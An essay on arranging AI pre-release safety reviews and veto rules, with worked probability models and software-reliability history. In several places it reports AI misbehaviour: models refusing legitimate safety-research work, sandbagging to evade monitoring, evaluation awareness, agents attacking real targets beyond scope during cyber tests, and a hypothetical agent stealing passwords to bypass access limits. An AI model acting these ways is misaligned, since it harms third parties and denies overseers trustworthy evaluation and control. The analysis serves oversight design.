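# The Order of Safety Reviews and the Right to Veto in AI Release Decisions

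## The reviews that precede a release and how they can be arranged

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, review each new model before releasing it to the public. Some reviewers measure what dangerous things the model could do or help with. Others study whether it behaves as its developer and users intend, and others attack the safeguards meant to stop people from using it to do harm. Someone then uses these findings to decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or change it and review it again. The developer can choose the order of the reviews, whether reviewers share what they know, and whether a reviewer can veto the release or only object to it. These choices affect how often dangerous models are released and how often harmless ones are held back.

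Reviewers assess a release candidate, which is the exact version of a model, with its safeguards, that the developer proposes to release. The version must be exact because training the model further, or changing only the filters around it, can invalidate an earlier finding. A gate is a point that a candidate may pass only with a stated approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes gates between research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each advance. A reviewer's remit is the set of hazards that the developer asks them to look for.

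### Capability, alignment and misuse

A capability review assesses what dangerous things a model could do or help with. The reviewers pick a field in which a model's help could lead to severe harm, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, and set the model tasks from it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This is a serious result for a capability reviewer because an attacker can run the model repeatedly until it succeeds.

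Capability reviewers often report a capability level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. A Capabilities Report then records whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI was preparing another version of these rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the details may have changed.

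An alignment review assesses whether the model acts as its developer and users intend, including when nobody supervises it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants at an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but found that two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to work on safety-relevant research tasks, citing concerns about the research's direction and scope and about involvement in self-training. A lab that planned to rely on the model for such research would want to know about these refusals.

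The result of an alignment review is therefore more a profile of behaviors than a single level. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported fewer reckless and destructive actions than with the previous version, fewer needless refusals, and a much lower tendency to leave flawed code unreported. It also reported "some concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is hard to say where a reviewer should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in such a list.

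A misuse review assesses whether safeguards stop people from using the model to do harm. These safeguards include the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test in which automated attackers converse with the model over several turns and adjust their approach based on its answers. The attackers get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. A model that gives unsafe help in one of every hundred conversations will probably pass if attackers get one attempt and fail if they get several hundred. The larger number better represents a determined attacker.

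OpenAI pairs its Capabilities Report with a Safeguards Report, which covers how the protections work and how effective they are. Other developers divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026), for example, lists tests of safeguards, an alignment assessment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities as separate parts.

### How the findings depend on one another

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats misuse and loss of control as risks with different remedies. Preventing misuse depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A single capability finding can still determine what the reviews of both risks must cover.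 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that when the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it named two pathways to harm that its safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model for attacks, and the model taking unauthorised action itself. Anthropic likewise used its test results in choosing the safeguard standard for Claude Opus 4.5. If the capability reviewers put the level too low, even careful misuse and alignment reviewers will use the wrong standard.

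Doubts about alignment weaken trust in the other two results, because a model may behave differently in a test. It might deliberately underperform, or sandbag, and so hide a dangerous skill from the capability reviewer. It might also refuse a harmful request only because it recognises the request as a test, in which case the misuse reviewer learns little about what it would do for a customer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without detection, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's result does not establish whether a model would underperform this way unprompted, which is harder to test.

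Evidence relevant to one review can also turn up in another. In July 2026 AISI ran two of its cyber challenges, which measure skill at intrusion. According to AISI's paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI found 19 instances in 122 attempts of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack (an attack through software on which the target relies) and opened a GitHub account to pursue it. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 instances involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, and the task prompt had named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. Because this was a capability test, an alignment reviewer with no access to the capability reviewer's logs would have missed some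 of the year's more striking alignment evidence.

### Three ways to arrange the reviews

Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding agent to software firms. The agent writes programs, runs commands on a computer and browses the web, and a classifier blocks requests for attack tools. Three reviewers assess the agent before release, one each for capability, alignment and misuse.

In sequential review, the reviewers work one after another, and a stop at one review ends or suspends the process. In parallel review, they work at the same time and do not pool their evidence. In joint review, they pool their evidence and examine the candidate together. For the coding agent the three arrangements look like this:

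```
SEQUENTIAL
coding agent → capability → misuse → alignment → decision
                   ↓           ↓          ↓
                 stop        stop       stop

PARALLEL
             ┌→ capability → verdict ─┐
coding agent ├→ misuse     → verdict ─┼→ decision
             └→ alignment  → verdict ─┘

JOINT
             ┌ capability ┐
coding agent → misuse     → pooled evidence → joint finding → decision
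             └ alignment  ┘
```

Sequential review makes sense because safeguards depend on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's published rules, which have roughly this form: capability evaluation, a plan for safeguards if the model exceeds a threshold, evaluation of the safeguards, and a go/no-go decision. Parallel review saves time and keeps one reviewer's opinion from influencing another's. Joint review may expose an interaction hazard, which arises from the combination of two properties that reviewers would not consider serious separately. For example, the coding agent might be moderately good at finding security flaws and have a mild habit of working around permission errors, and a reviewer who saw only one of these properties could dismiss it.

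A developer arranging its reviews chooses when they take place, whether the reviewers pool evidence, and whether they all examine the same version of the candidate. A developer who says that its reviews "run in parallel" has usually specified only the timing. Evidence sharing can vary under any timing. In a sequence, the misuse reviewer may receive the capability reviewer's full logs, only the verdict, or nothing, and reviewers who work in the same week may likewise share everything or nothing.

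Reviewers often test different configurations of a model, and for good reasons. OpenAI explained that AISI switched off the cyber classifiers in its July evaluation to measure underlying capability. Souly and Kirk's team had a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. The set-up varies even within the card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, without the production safeguards, but tested the model's conduct towards users under 18 with the protections for minors in place. Testing the bare model shows the developer how much protection the safeguards must provide. Still, three approvals of three configurations do not amount to approval of the candidate that customers will get. An approval can also become stale if the model later changes in a way that matters to that review. This may happen to the alignment reviewer's approval if the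 developer then retrains the coding agent to fix a fault that the misuse reviewer found.

### Stops, objections and errors

Whoever makes the release decision after these reviews needs an account of how the findings bear on each other. A safety case can provide one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined setting. The setting matters for AI because a developer can put one model into many products. A safety case for a coding agent at a software firm would not cover the same agent at a power station.

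A veto is the power of one person or body to stop a release against the wishes of the others. An override is the power to release despite a reviewer's objection. If someone above a reviewer holds an override, the reviewer's objection is only advisory. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject. In a sequential review, any reviewer can halt the process, but this amounts to a veto only if nobody can restart the process over that reviewer's objection.

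The review process as a whole can make two kinds of error. A miss is the release of a candidate with a serious hazard that the reviews should have caught, and a false stop is the blocking of a candidate that was safe enough to release. One reviewer's mistake doesn't always lead to either error, since a colleague may still catch an overlooked hazard and an objection made without good cause may not prevail. Any comparison of arrangements has to count both errors, because a developer could avoid every miss by releasing nothing and every false stop by releasing everything.

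### What independence can mean

Three approvals are worth more than one only to the extent that one reviewer can be wrong when the others are right. Safety engineers have long worried about machines failing together. McDermid and colleagues distinguish common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design, from common cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several systems. They suggest applying the idea to the guardrails of AI models. It also applies to reviewers, and it shows why "independent" is too vague a word for them, because reviewers can be separate people, work from separate evidence, use separate methods, answer to separate managers or have separate employers.

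Separate reviewers may still read the same test log, in which case a fault in the log misleads them all. Using separate evidence reduces this risk and can change the verdict. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour in a simulation on over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Later that month, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results may well be correct, because a model can behave better in ordinary office work and worse in a hacking exercise. A decision-maker with only one of the reports would have been misled.

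Reviews can share methods even when their people and data differ. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the automated evaluators in Anthropic's assessment came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Reviews can also share a reporting line. Two reviewers with different data and tools may both answer to the executive who promised customers a launch date, and their methods do not protect them from that executive's influence.

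Employment by a separate organisation is the most visible form of independence and the one the public is most likely to have in mind, but it is still uncommon. Much of the testing takes place inside the developers, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. That month OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope and agreed access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run. These assessors have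 their own staff and methods and no manager at OpenAI, but their evidence depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. Readers of a developer's own reports depend even more on what the developer chooses to disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's comment on such reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

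McDermid and colleagues note that in many industries the degree of independent scrutiny rises with the potential for harm. For AI, one would also have to specify the kind of independence, since a developer can obtain one kind without the others.

### The reviewers of the coding agent

To compare arrangements, we assume that each of the three invented reviewers misses a serious hazard within their competence 30% of the time and objects to a safe candidate 10% of the time. The 30% applies only when there is a hazard for that reviewer to find, and the 10% only when the candidate is safe enough to release.

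Both figures are made up, and a reader who finds them too harsh or too kind can substitute others. They keep the quality of the reviewers fixed while the arrangement varies, so that any change in the rate of misses or false stops comes from the arrangement. They leave open whether a given hazard lies within one reviewer's remit or all three, how many candidates have a serious hazard, and whether the reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

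## How separate verdicts combine into one decision

After each of the three reviewers has approved the coding agent or objected to it, the developer needs a rule for combining their verdicts into a decision. The rule could require one, two or three objections to stop the release. This choice greatly affects the rates of misses and false stops.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analyzed how firms choose among investment projects. They compared a hierarchy, in which every evaluator must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. Koh (1994), in *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that academic publishing is a polyarchy, because an author can send a paper that one journal has rejected to another. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and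 Polyarchies*, added the committee, in which every member evaluates the project and a set number must approve.

Evaluators err, so each arrangement accepts some bad projects and rejects some good ones. For a release candidate, the first error is a miss and the second a false stop. Suppose that each of *n* reviewers approves a candidate with probability *a*, that their errors are independent, and that the developer releases the candidate if at least *k* of them approve. Then

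```
P(release) = Σ C(n, j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(n − j),   summed over j = k, …, n
```

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick the *j* reviewers who approve. A hierarchy sets *k* equal to *n*, and a polyarchy sets *k* to 1.

The coding agent has three reviewers. If it has a serious hazard that all three are competent to find, each mistakenly approves it with probability 0.3. If it is safe, each approves it with probability 0.9. When one objection stops the release, a hazardous agent is released only if all three reviewers miss the hazard, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. A safe agent is stopped if at least one reviewer objects, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

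If the developer stops a release only when at least two reviewers object, the hazard also gets through when exactly one reviewer finds it, which adds 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 18.9 percentage points, to the miss rate. A false stop now requires two mistaken objections, which is rare. If all three must object, the hazard gets through unless every reviewer finds it, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%.

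| Objections needed to stop | Arrangement | Misses | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hierarchy | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two | Committee with majority rule | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Three | Polyarchy | 65.7% | 0.1% |

No row is best in both columns, and this doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Sah and Stiglitz prove that requiring more approvals from the same group always makes the group less likely to accept a project, good or bad. A developer that wants fewer errors of both kinds needs better reviewers, more reviewers, or more information from each than a yes or no. The model excludes the last option because Sah and Stiglitz assume it is impractical or impossible for evaluators to share everything they know, so each passes on only a verdict.

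The model also holds error rates fixed, whereas real reviewers may vote strategically or search less hard when they know that others will check. With fixed error rates, a hierarchy that reviews one level at a time makes the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity. Reviewing in sequence saves some work because reviews stop after the first objection, but it takes longer. The saving is small for the coding agent, since most candidates are presumably safe and a safe candidate goes through 2.7 reviews on average, compared with 1.4 for a hazardous one.

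### What a miss has to cost

To choose between the rules, a developer has to know how common serious hazards are and how bad a miss is compared with a false stop. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of candidates have a serious hazard that all three reviewers could find. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are hazardous and 950 are safe. The majority rule releases about 11 of the hazardous candidates and blocks about 27 of the safe ones. The one-objection rule releases one or two hazardous candidates and blocks about 257 safe ones. Switching from the majority rule to the one-objection rule therefore prevents about 9.5 misses and adds about 231 false stops. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false stop.

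Two approvals outweigh one objection when the reviewers are equally good, which is why this threshold is higher than ordinary caution might suggest. A reviewer approves hazardous candidates a third as often as safe ones (30% against 90%), so two approvals divide the odds of a hazard by nine. A reviewer objects to hazardous candidates seven times as often as to safe ones (70% against 10%), so an objection multiplies the odds by seven. After two approvals and one objection, the probability of a hazard is about 3.9%, lower than the 5% before any review, but the developer still blocks the candidate under the one-objection rule.

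Sah and Stiglitz give the general condition. In the language of release decisions, a developer should require every reviewer's approval when

```
share hazardous × cost of a miss            (a_safe)^(n−1)     1 − a_safe
─────────────────────────────────────   ≥   (──────)       ×   ──────────
share safe × cost of a false stop           (a_haz )           1 − a_haz
```

where *a_safe* and *a_haz* are a reviewer's chances of approving a safe and a hazardous candidate. With the figures for the coding agent, the right-hand side is 3² × 1/7, which again gives a cost ratio of about 24. The threshold moves a lot with the frequency of hazards. It rises to about 127 if only 1% of candidates are hazardous and falls to about 5 if 20% are. Koh found a similar pattern for larger groups of evaluators, with hierarchies suited to poor pools of projects and polyarchies to good ones.

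The better rule also depends on how readily the reviewers approve. For two evaluators, equal numbers of good and bad projects, and equal stakes, Sah and Stiglitz show that the hierarchy earns more than the polyarchy if the chances of approving a good project and a bad one add up to more than 1. For the coding agent's reviewers, they add up to 1.2. Requiring all reviewers to agree works better than accepting a single approval when they are lenient, but worse when they are strict.

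Even when the one-objection rule allows a release, the remaining risk may be too high. Three approvals reduce the probability of a hazard to about 1 in 514. If a miss does more than 513 times as much harm as a false stop, the developer should withhold the coding agent even when everyone approves it. Sah and Stiglitz set such cases aside by assuming that some acceptance rule is worth having. That assumption is less safe for AI releases. A false stop may cost a few weeks of sales, while a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could do far more than 513 times as much harm. The developer also bears most of the harm from a false stop, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss, so a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to choose too lax a rule.

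### Why the extreme rules are seldom optimal

A developer that can pay for more reviews would naturally respond to one objection by asking another reviewer, but a strict hierarchy doesn't allow this. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best procedure when each additional review has a cost. After each verdict, the organisation counts the approvals so far. It accepts the project if there are enough, rejects it if there are too few, and otherwise orders another review. The range of approval counts that justifies another review narrows as fewer reviewers remain, and it is narrower from the start if reviews are expensive.

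The hierarchy and the polyarchy are special cases of this procedure, and Koh shows that they are optimal only under stringent conditions. A hierarchy is optimal only when the team is just large enough for its evaluations to be worth having. If the team is smaller, the organisation does better to reject every project without review, and if it is larger, a less extreme rule does better. The polyarchy has the same weakness in reverse. Koh's result comes from a model, not a survey of real organisations, so "rarely optimal" means that the conditions are narrow.

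Koh's result is easier to see in a large team than in a small one, because votes come in whole numbers. With only three reviewers, the one-objection rule is best whenever a miss is between 24 and 513 times as bad as a false stop. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad, and the developer hires two more reviewers as skilled as the first three. It should then require two objections to stop a release. Five reviewers under this rule miss 3.1% of hazards and wrongly stop 8.1% of safe candidates, while three reviewers under the one-objection rule miss 2.7% and wrongly stop 27.1%. The larger team gives nearly the same protection and cuts false stops by more than two thirds, but it requires two more reviews.

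On this evidence, giving every reviewer a veto looks like a crude way for a small team to decide. But Koh assumes that all evaluators are equally skilled, which doesn't hold when a developer appoints separate reviewers for capability, alignment and misuse.

### When only one reviewer can see the hazard

Suppose the coding agent behaves well in short sessions, but when it works alone for hours, it copies passwords it finds and uses them to get past access limits. Only the alignment reviewer runs sessions long enough to observe this. The capability reviewer measures the agent's skill at finding security flaws, and the misuse reviewer tries to get it to write attack tools. Neither has a test that would expose the habit, so each objects 10% of the time, as often as they would to a safe candidate. The alignment reviewer still finds the hazard 70% of the time.

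Under the one-objection rule, the agent gets through only if the alignment reviewer misses the habit and neither colleague objects for some other reason. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 24.3%, so the rule stops the agent 75.7% of the time. The majority rule stops it only 13.6% of the time, because even when the alignment reviewer finds the habit, at least one of the two colleagues must also object by mistake, which happens only 19% of the time. Requiring all three to object stops the agent 0.7% of the time.

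The main formal argument for giving specialists a veto is that majority voting works when each vote is evidence about the same question, and here two of the three votes are not. The capability reviewer's approval is equally likely whether or not the agent steals passwords, so it is not evidence that the agent doesn't steal them. If 5% of candidates have a hazard of this kind, the alignment reviewer's objection raises the probability to about 27%, and the other two reviewers' approvals don't change it. Stopping the release is then worthwhile if releasing a hazardous candidate does more than 2.7 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. When the reviewers all had the same competence, the threshold for a lone objection was 24 times.

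A decision-maker who knows who objected, and about what, can use the lower figure. A rule that counts every objection does less well, with a break-even ratio of about 7.4 in this example, because it also counts mistaken objections from people with no relevant evidence. The developer might therefore give a veto to the alignment reviewer alone and let the other two stop the release only if they both object. That rule would stop the password thief 70.3% of the time and wrongly stop only 10.9% of safe candidates.

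However, the developer has to guess in advance whose field the hidden hazard will be in. If only the misuse reviewer can see it, the same rule stops the agent only 16.3% of the time. A developer that cannot guess has to give each specialist a veto and accept the 27.1% rate of false stops. Remits also overlap more in practice than in this example. AISI's capability tests, for instance, turned up evidence about alignment. Realistic cases probably fall between a hazard that every reviewer can see and one that only a single specialist can see, and the argument for a veto weakens as more reviewers can check the specialist's claim.

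### When reviewers overlook the same things

So far we have assumed that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that if the alignment reviewer overlooks a hazard that all three could find, the other two are no more likely than usual to overlook it. The low miss rate of 2.7% depends on this assumption, which is the weakest part of the calculation.

Suppose instead that all three reviewers share a blind spot covering 20% of hazards, so none of them objects to those. Each reviewer's overall miss rate stays at 30% if each independently misses 12.5% of the remaining hazards. All three now miss a hazard with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%. Each reviewer misses as many hazards as before, but the one-objection rule lets through more than seven times as many.

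The majority rule's miss rate rises much less, from 21.6% to 23.4%, because it was already high. The one-objection rule therefore prevents far fewer additional misses than before, while its false stops stay at 27.1% as long as mistaken objections remain independent. With a 5% chance of a hazard, it beats the majority rule only if a miss is more than about 140 times as bad as a false stop. A shared blind spot undermines the case for letting any reviewer stop a release over a hazard that everyone could see. It doesn't affect the argument for specialists, which concerns hazards that only one reviewer could have found.

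Shared blind spots could easily arise in AI reviews, for example when a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Reviewers can also fail together without a shared blind spot, because some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose three reviewers work separately, each missing 10% of easy hazards and 50% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer then misses 30% of hazards on average. If every hazard were equally hard to find, 2.7% would get past all three. Instead 6.3% do, more than twice as many, because most of the hazards that all three miss are hard ones.

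### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

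Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, as part of a simple anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

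Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the excess of shared failures was about 100 standard deviations.

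The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it fail in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be 180 degrees as well as zero, and handled only the zero case. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no problem with the specification. In their preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so the distance between the programmers had not prevented shared faults. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

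The result started a long quarrel with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the system produces no wrong result.

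Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when it needs one. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard cases. A later UCLA study reported few identical faults, but it didn't test whether failures were independent, and different faults can still make programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a study of 20 programs from four universities, led by David Eckhardt of NASA. Eckhardt's group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also found that failures were not independent.

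Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence, but they acknowledged that they had not shown voting to be useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. That is a large improvement, but groups of three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed only about once in a million cases.

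The question has come back because AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 23 AI models writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entrance test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In AI reviews, the capability reviewer's finding is something like a specification, since the alignment and misuse reviewers both rely on it.

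Using different models only partly helps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes among the solutions. Groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, that share dropped below 30%. This should worry developers whose automated evaluators belong to the same model family as the model under review, though the percentages may not apply there because writing code is a different task from judging a model.

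### The limits of layered defence

Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one, but more slowly than the Swiss cheese model often leads people to expect. In that model, each check is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. People tend to imagine the holes scattered at random, so they can overestimate how much safety each extra slice adds. Knight and Leveson's programmers left many of their faults in the same places, so the holes in their programs lined up more often than random scattering would predict.

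It also hides the false stops that each slice adds. If the developer of the coding agent adds a fourth reviewer with the same blind spots as the first three, and keeps the one-objection rule, misses fall from 20.2% to 20.0% while false stops rise from 27.1% to 34.4%. The new reviewer does almost nothing except block more safe models. For a hazard that only one specialist can see, such as the password theft, there was only one slice, no matter how many reviewers signed the approval.

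For the hazards that matter most, it is hard to find out how often different reviewers would miss the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish by experiment that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Knight and Leveson note that the standard for critical systems in civil aviation is in practice no more than one failure in a billion hours. An AI developer has far less data than an aircraft manufacturer because it releases only a handful of major models a year and hopes never to see a catastrophic miss. It could plant known faults in test versions of a model and count how often its reviewers overlook the same ones. This would at least replace the invented 20% with a measurement, although planted faults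 may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

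## The order of reviews and the fixes made between them

The error rates in the previous section did not depend on which reviewer went first. When one objection stops a release, the developer releases only the candidates that all three reviewers approve, and the order of the reviews doesn't change which candidates those are. The coding agent that steals passwords, for example, gets through 24.3% of the time in all six possible orders. The order still makes no difference if the reviewers' errors are not independent, although more hazards get through when the reviewers share a blind spot.

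### When the order makes no difference

Ficco and Karamychev (2005), in *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures*, trace this result to Sah and Stiglitz and the economists who followed them. They note that Visser later found the same for fully rational evaluators who cannot tell one another what they have learned. For release reviews, the result depends on four assumptions:

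- The developer doesn't change the candidate between reviews.
- Earlier reviews don't affect a later reviewer's accuracy, whether through their verdicts, their findings or the time they leave.
- The developer judges each candidate on its own and releases it only if it passes every review.
- Only the decision matters, not the cost of reaching it.

As with unanimity, the order of reviews doesn't affect the outcome under majority rule, because the number of approvals is the same in any order. The more important condition is that each candidate is judged on its own. A developer may have several late versions of a model and want to release the best one, and Ficco and Karamychev show that order then makes a difference. In their model, one reviewer draws up a shortlist and another picks from it. If the second reviewer can't see the first one's findings, the developer does better when the more accurate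 reviewer goes first. That reviewer can safely drop every version that looked bad as long as another looked good, because the weaker reviewer's opinion could never outweigh theirs. In the reverse order, the weaker reviewer may discard the version that the stronger one would have picked.

The order of the reviewers has a modest effect. Suppose there are two versions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and two reviewers who judge a version correctly 80% and 70% of the time. The developer ends up with a good version 68.2% of the time if the better reviewer goes first, and 66.3% if that reviewer goes second. If the second reviewer can read the first one's findings, the figure is 68.2% in either order. Ficco and Karamychev compare a second reviewer who can read the findings to an engineer reading another engineer's report, and one who can't to a salesman who can't follow the report. A misuse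 reviewer who hears only "approved" from the capability reviewer is in the salesman's position.

### The cheapest order

Order also matters once the developer counts the cost of reviewing, because a candidate that one reviewer stops never reaches the next. Let *c* be the cost of a review in reviewer-days, and *s* the probability that it stops a candidate that reaches it. For two neighbouring reviews, A and B, the expected cost is

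```
A before B:   c_A + (1 − s_A) · c_B
B before A:   c_B + (1 − s_B) · c_A
```

The first line is smaller when c_A/s_A is smaller than c_B/s_B. Swapping the two reviews doesn't affect the cost of any others, since the same share of candidates, (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B), gets past both. The developer can therefore keep swapping neighbouring reviews until they run from the lowest cost per stop (c/s) to the highest, and no other order will cost less.

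Here are some new illustrative figures for the coding agent. The chance of a stop includes both justified and mistaken objections.

| Review | Reviewer-days | Chance of a stop | Days per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 5% | 40 |
| Alignment | 5 | 10% | 50 |
| Misuse | 10 | 40% | 25 |

The ratio rule puts the misuse review first, even though it takes the longest, because it stops 40% of candidates. Doing misuse, then capability, then alignment takes an average of 10 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 5, or 14.05 reviewer-days per candidate. Doing the shortest review first (capability, then alignment, then misuse) takes 2 + 0.95 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 10, or 15.30 reviewer-days. The ratio rule's order saves about 8%, and 51.3% of candidates pass in either order.

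This calculation is not quite right because it treats the stops as independent across the whole pool of candidates. An approval is some evidence that a candidate is safe, so it lowers the chance that the next reviewer will object. In the earlier example, where 5% of candidates had a hazard that everyone could find, the chance of an objection falls from 13% at the first review to 11% at the second. A developer with good records could correct for this by using each review's stop rate among candidates that had passed the earlier reviews.

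Parallel review takes 17 reviewer-days, because every reviewer finishes even if a colleague has already objected. But it takes only 10 calendar days, the length of the slowest review. Compared with the ratio rule, the developer spends 2.95 more reviewer-days and saves an average of 4.05 calendar days. Parallel review is therefore worthwhile if the developer would spend more than about 0.73 of a reviewer-day to avoid a day of delay. A company with customers waiting would presumably spend far more.

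Koh reaches a similar conclusion for equally skilled evaluators whose reviews all cost the same. If an extra review costs nothing, there is no reason to review in sequence. If delay is costly, the organisation should begin by running simultaneously the smallest number of reviews that could decide the outcome. For example, under majority rule with three reviewers, one verdict can't decide the outcome, so two reviewers could start together and the third could join only if they disagree.

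### Why capability might go first anyway

Under the ratio rule, the misuse reviewer starts before anyone has measured what the model can do. Putting the capability review first and keeping the misuse review second raises the expected effort only from 14.05 to 14.35 reviewer-days. If the capability results shorten the ten-day misuse review by even a third of a day, the capability-first order takes less effort. They could easily do so for the coding agent. If the capability reviewer finds that the agent is good at breaking into cloud accounts and poor at writing malware, the misuse reviewer knows which requests to try on the classifier.

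Earlier reviewers can also need findings from later ones. For example, an alignment reviewer may discover that the agent is underperforming on purpose, which the capability reviewer needed to know at the start. No order gives every reviewer all the findings they would want, and a later reviewer may defer to an earlier verdict when they should be checking it.

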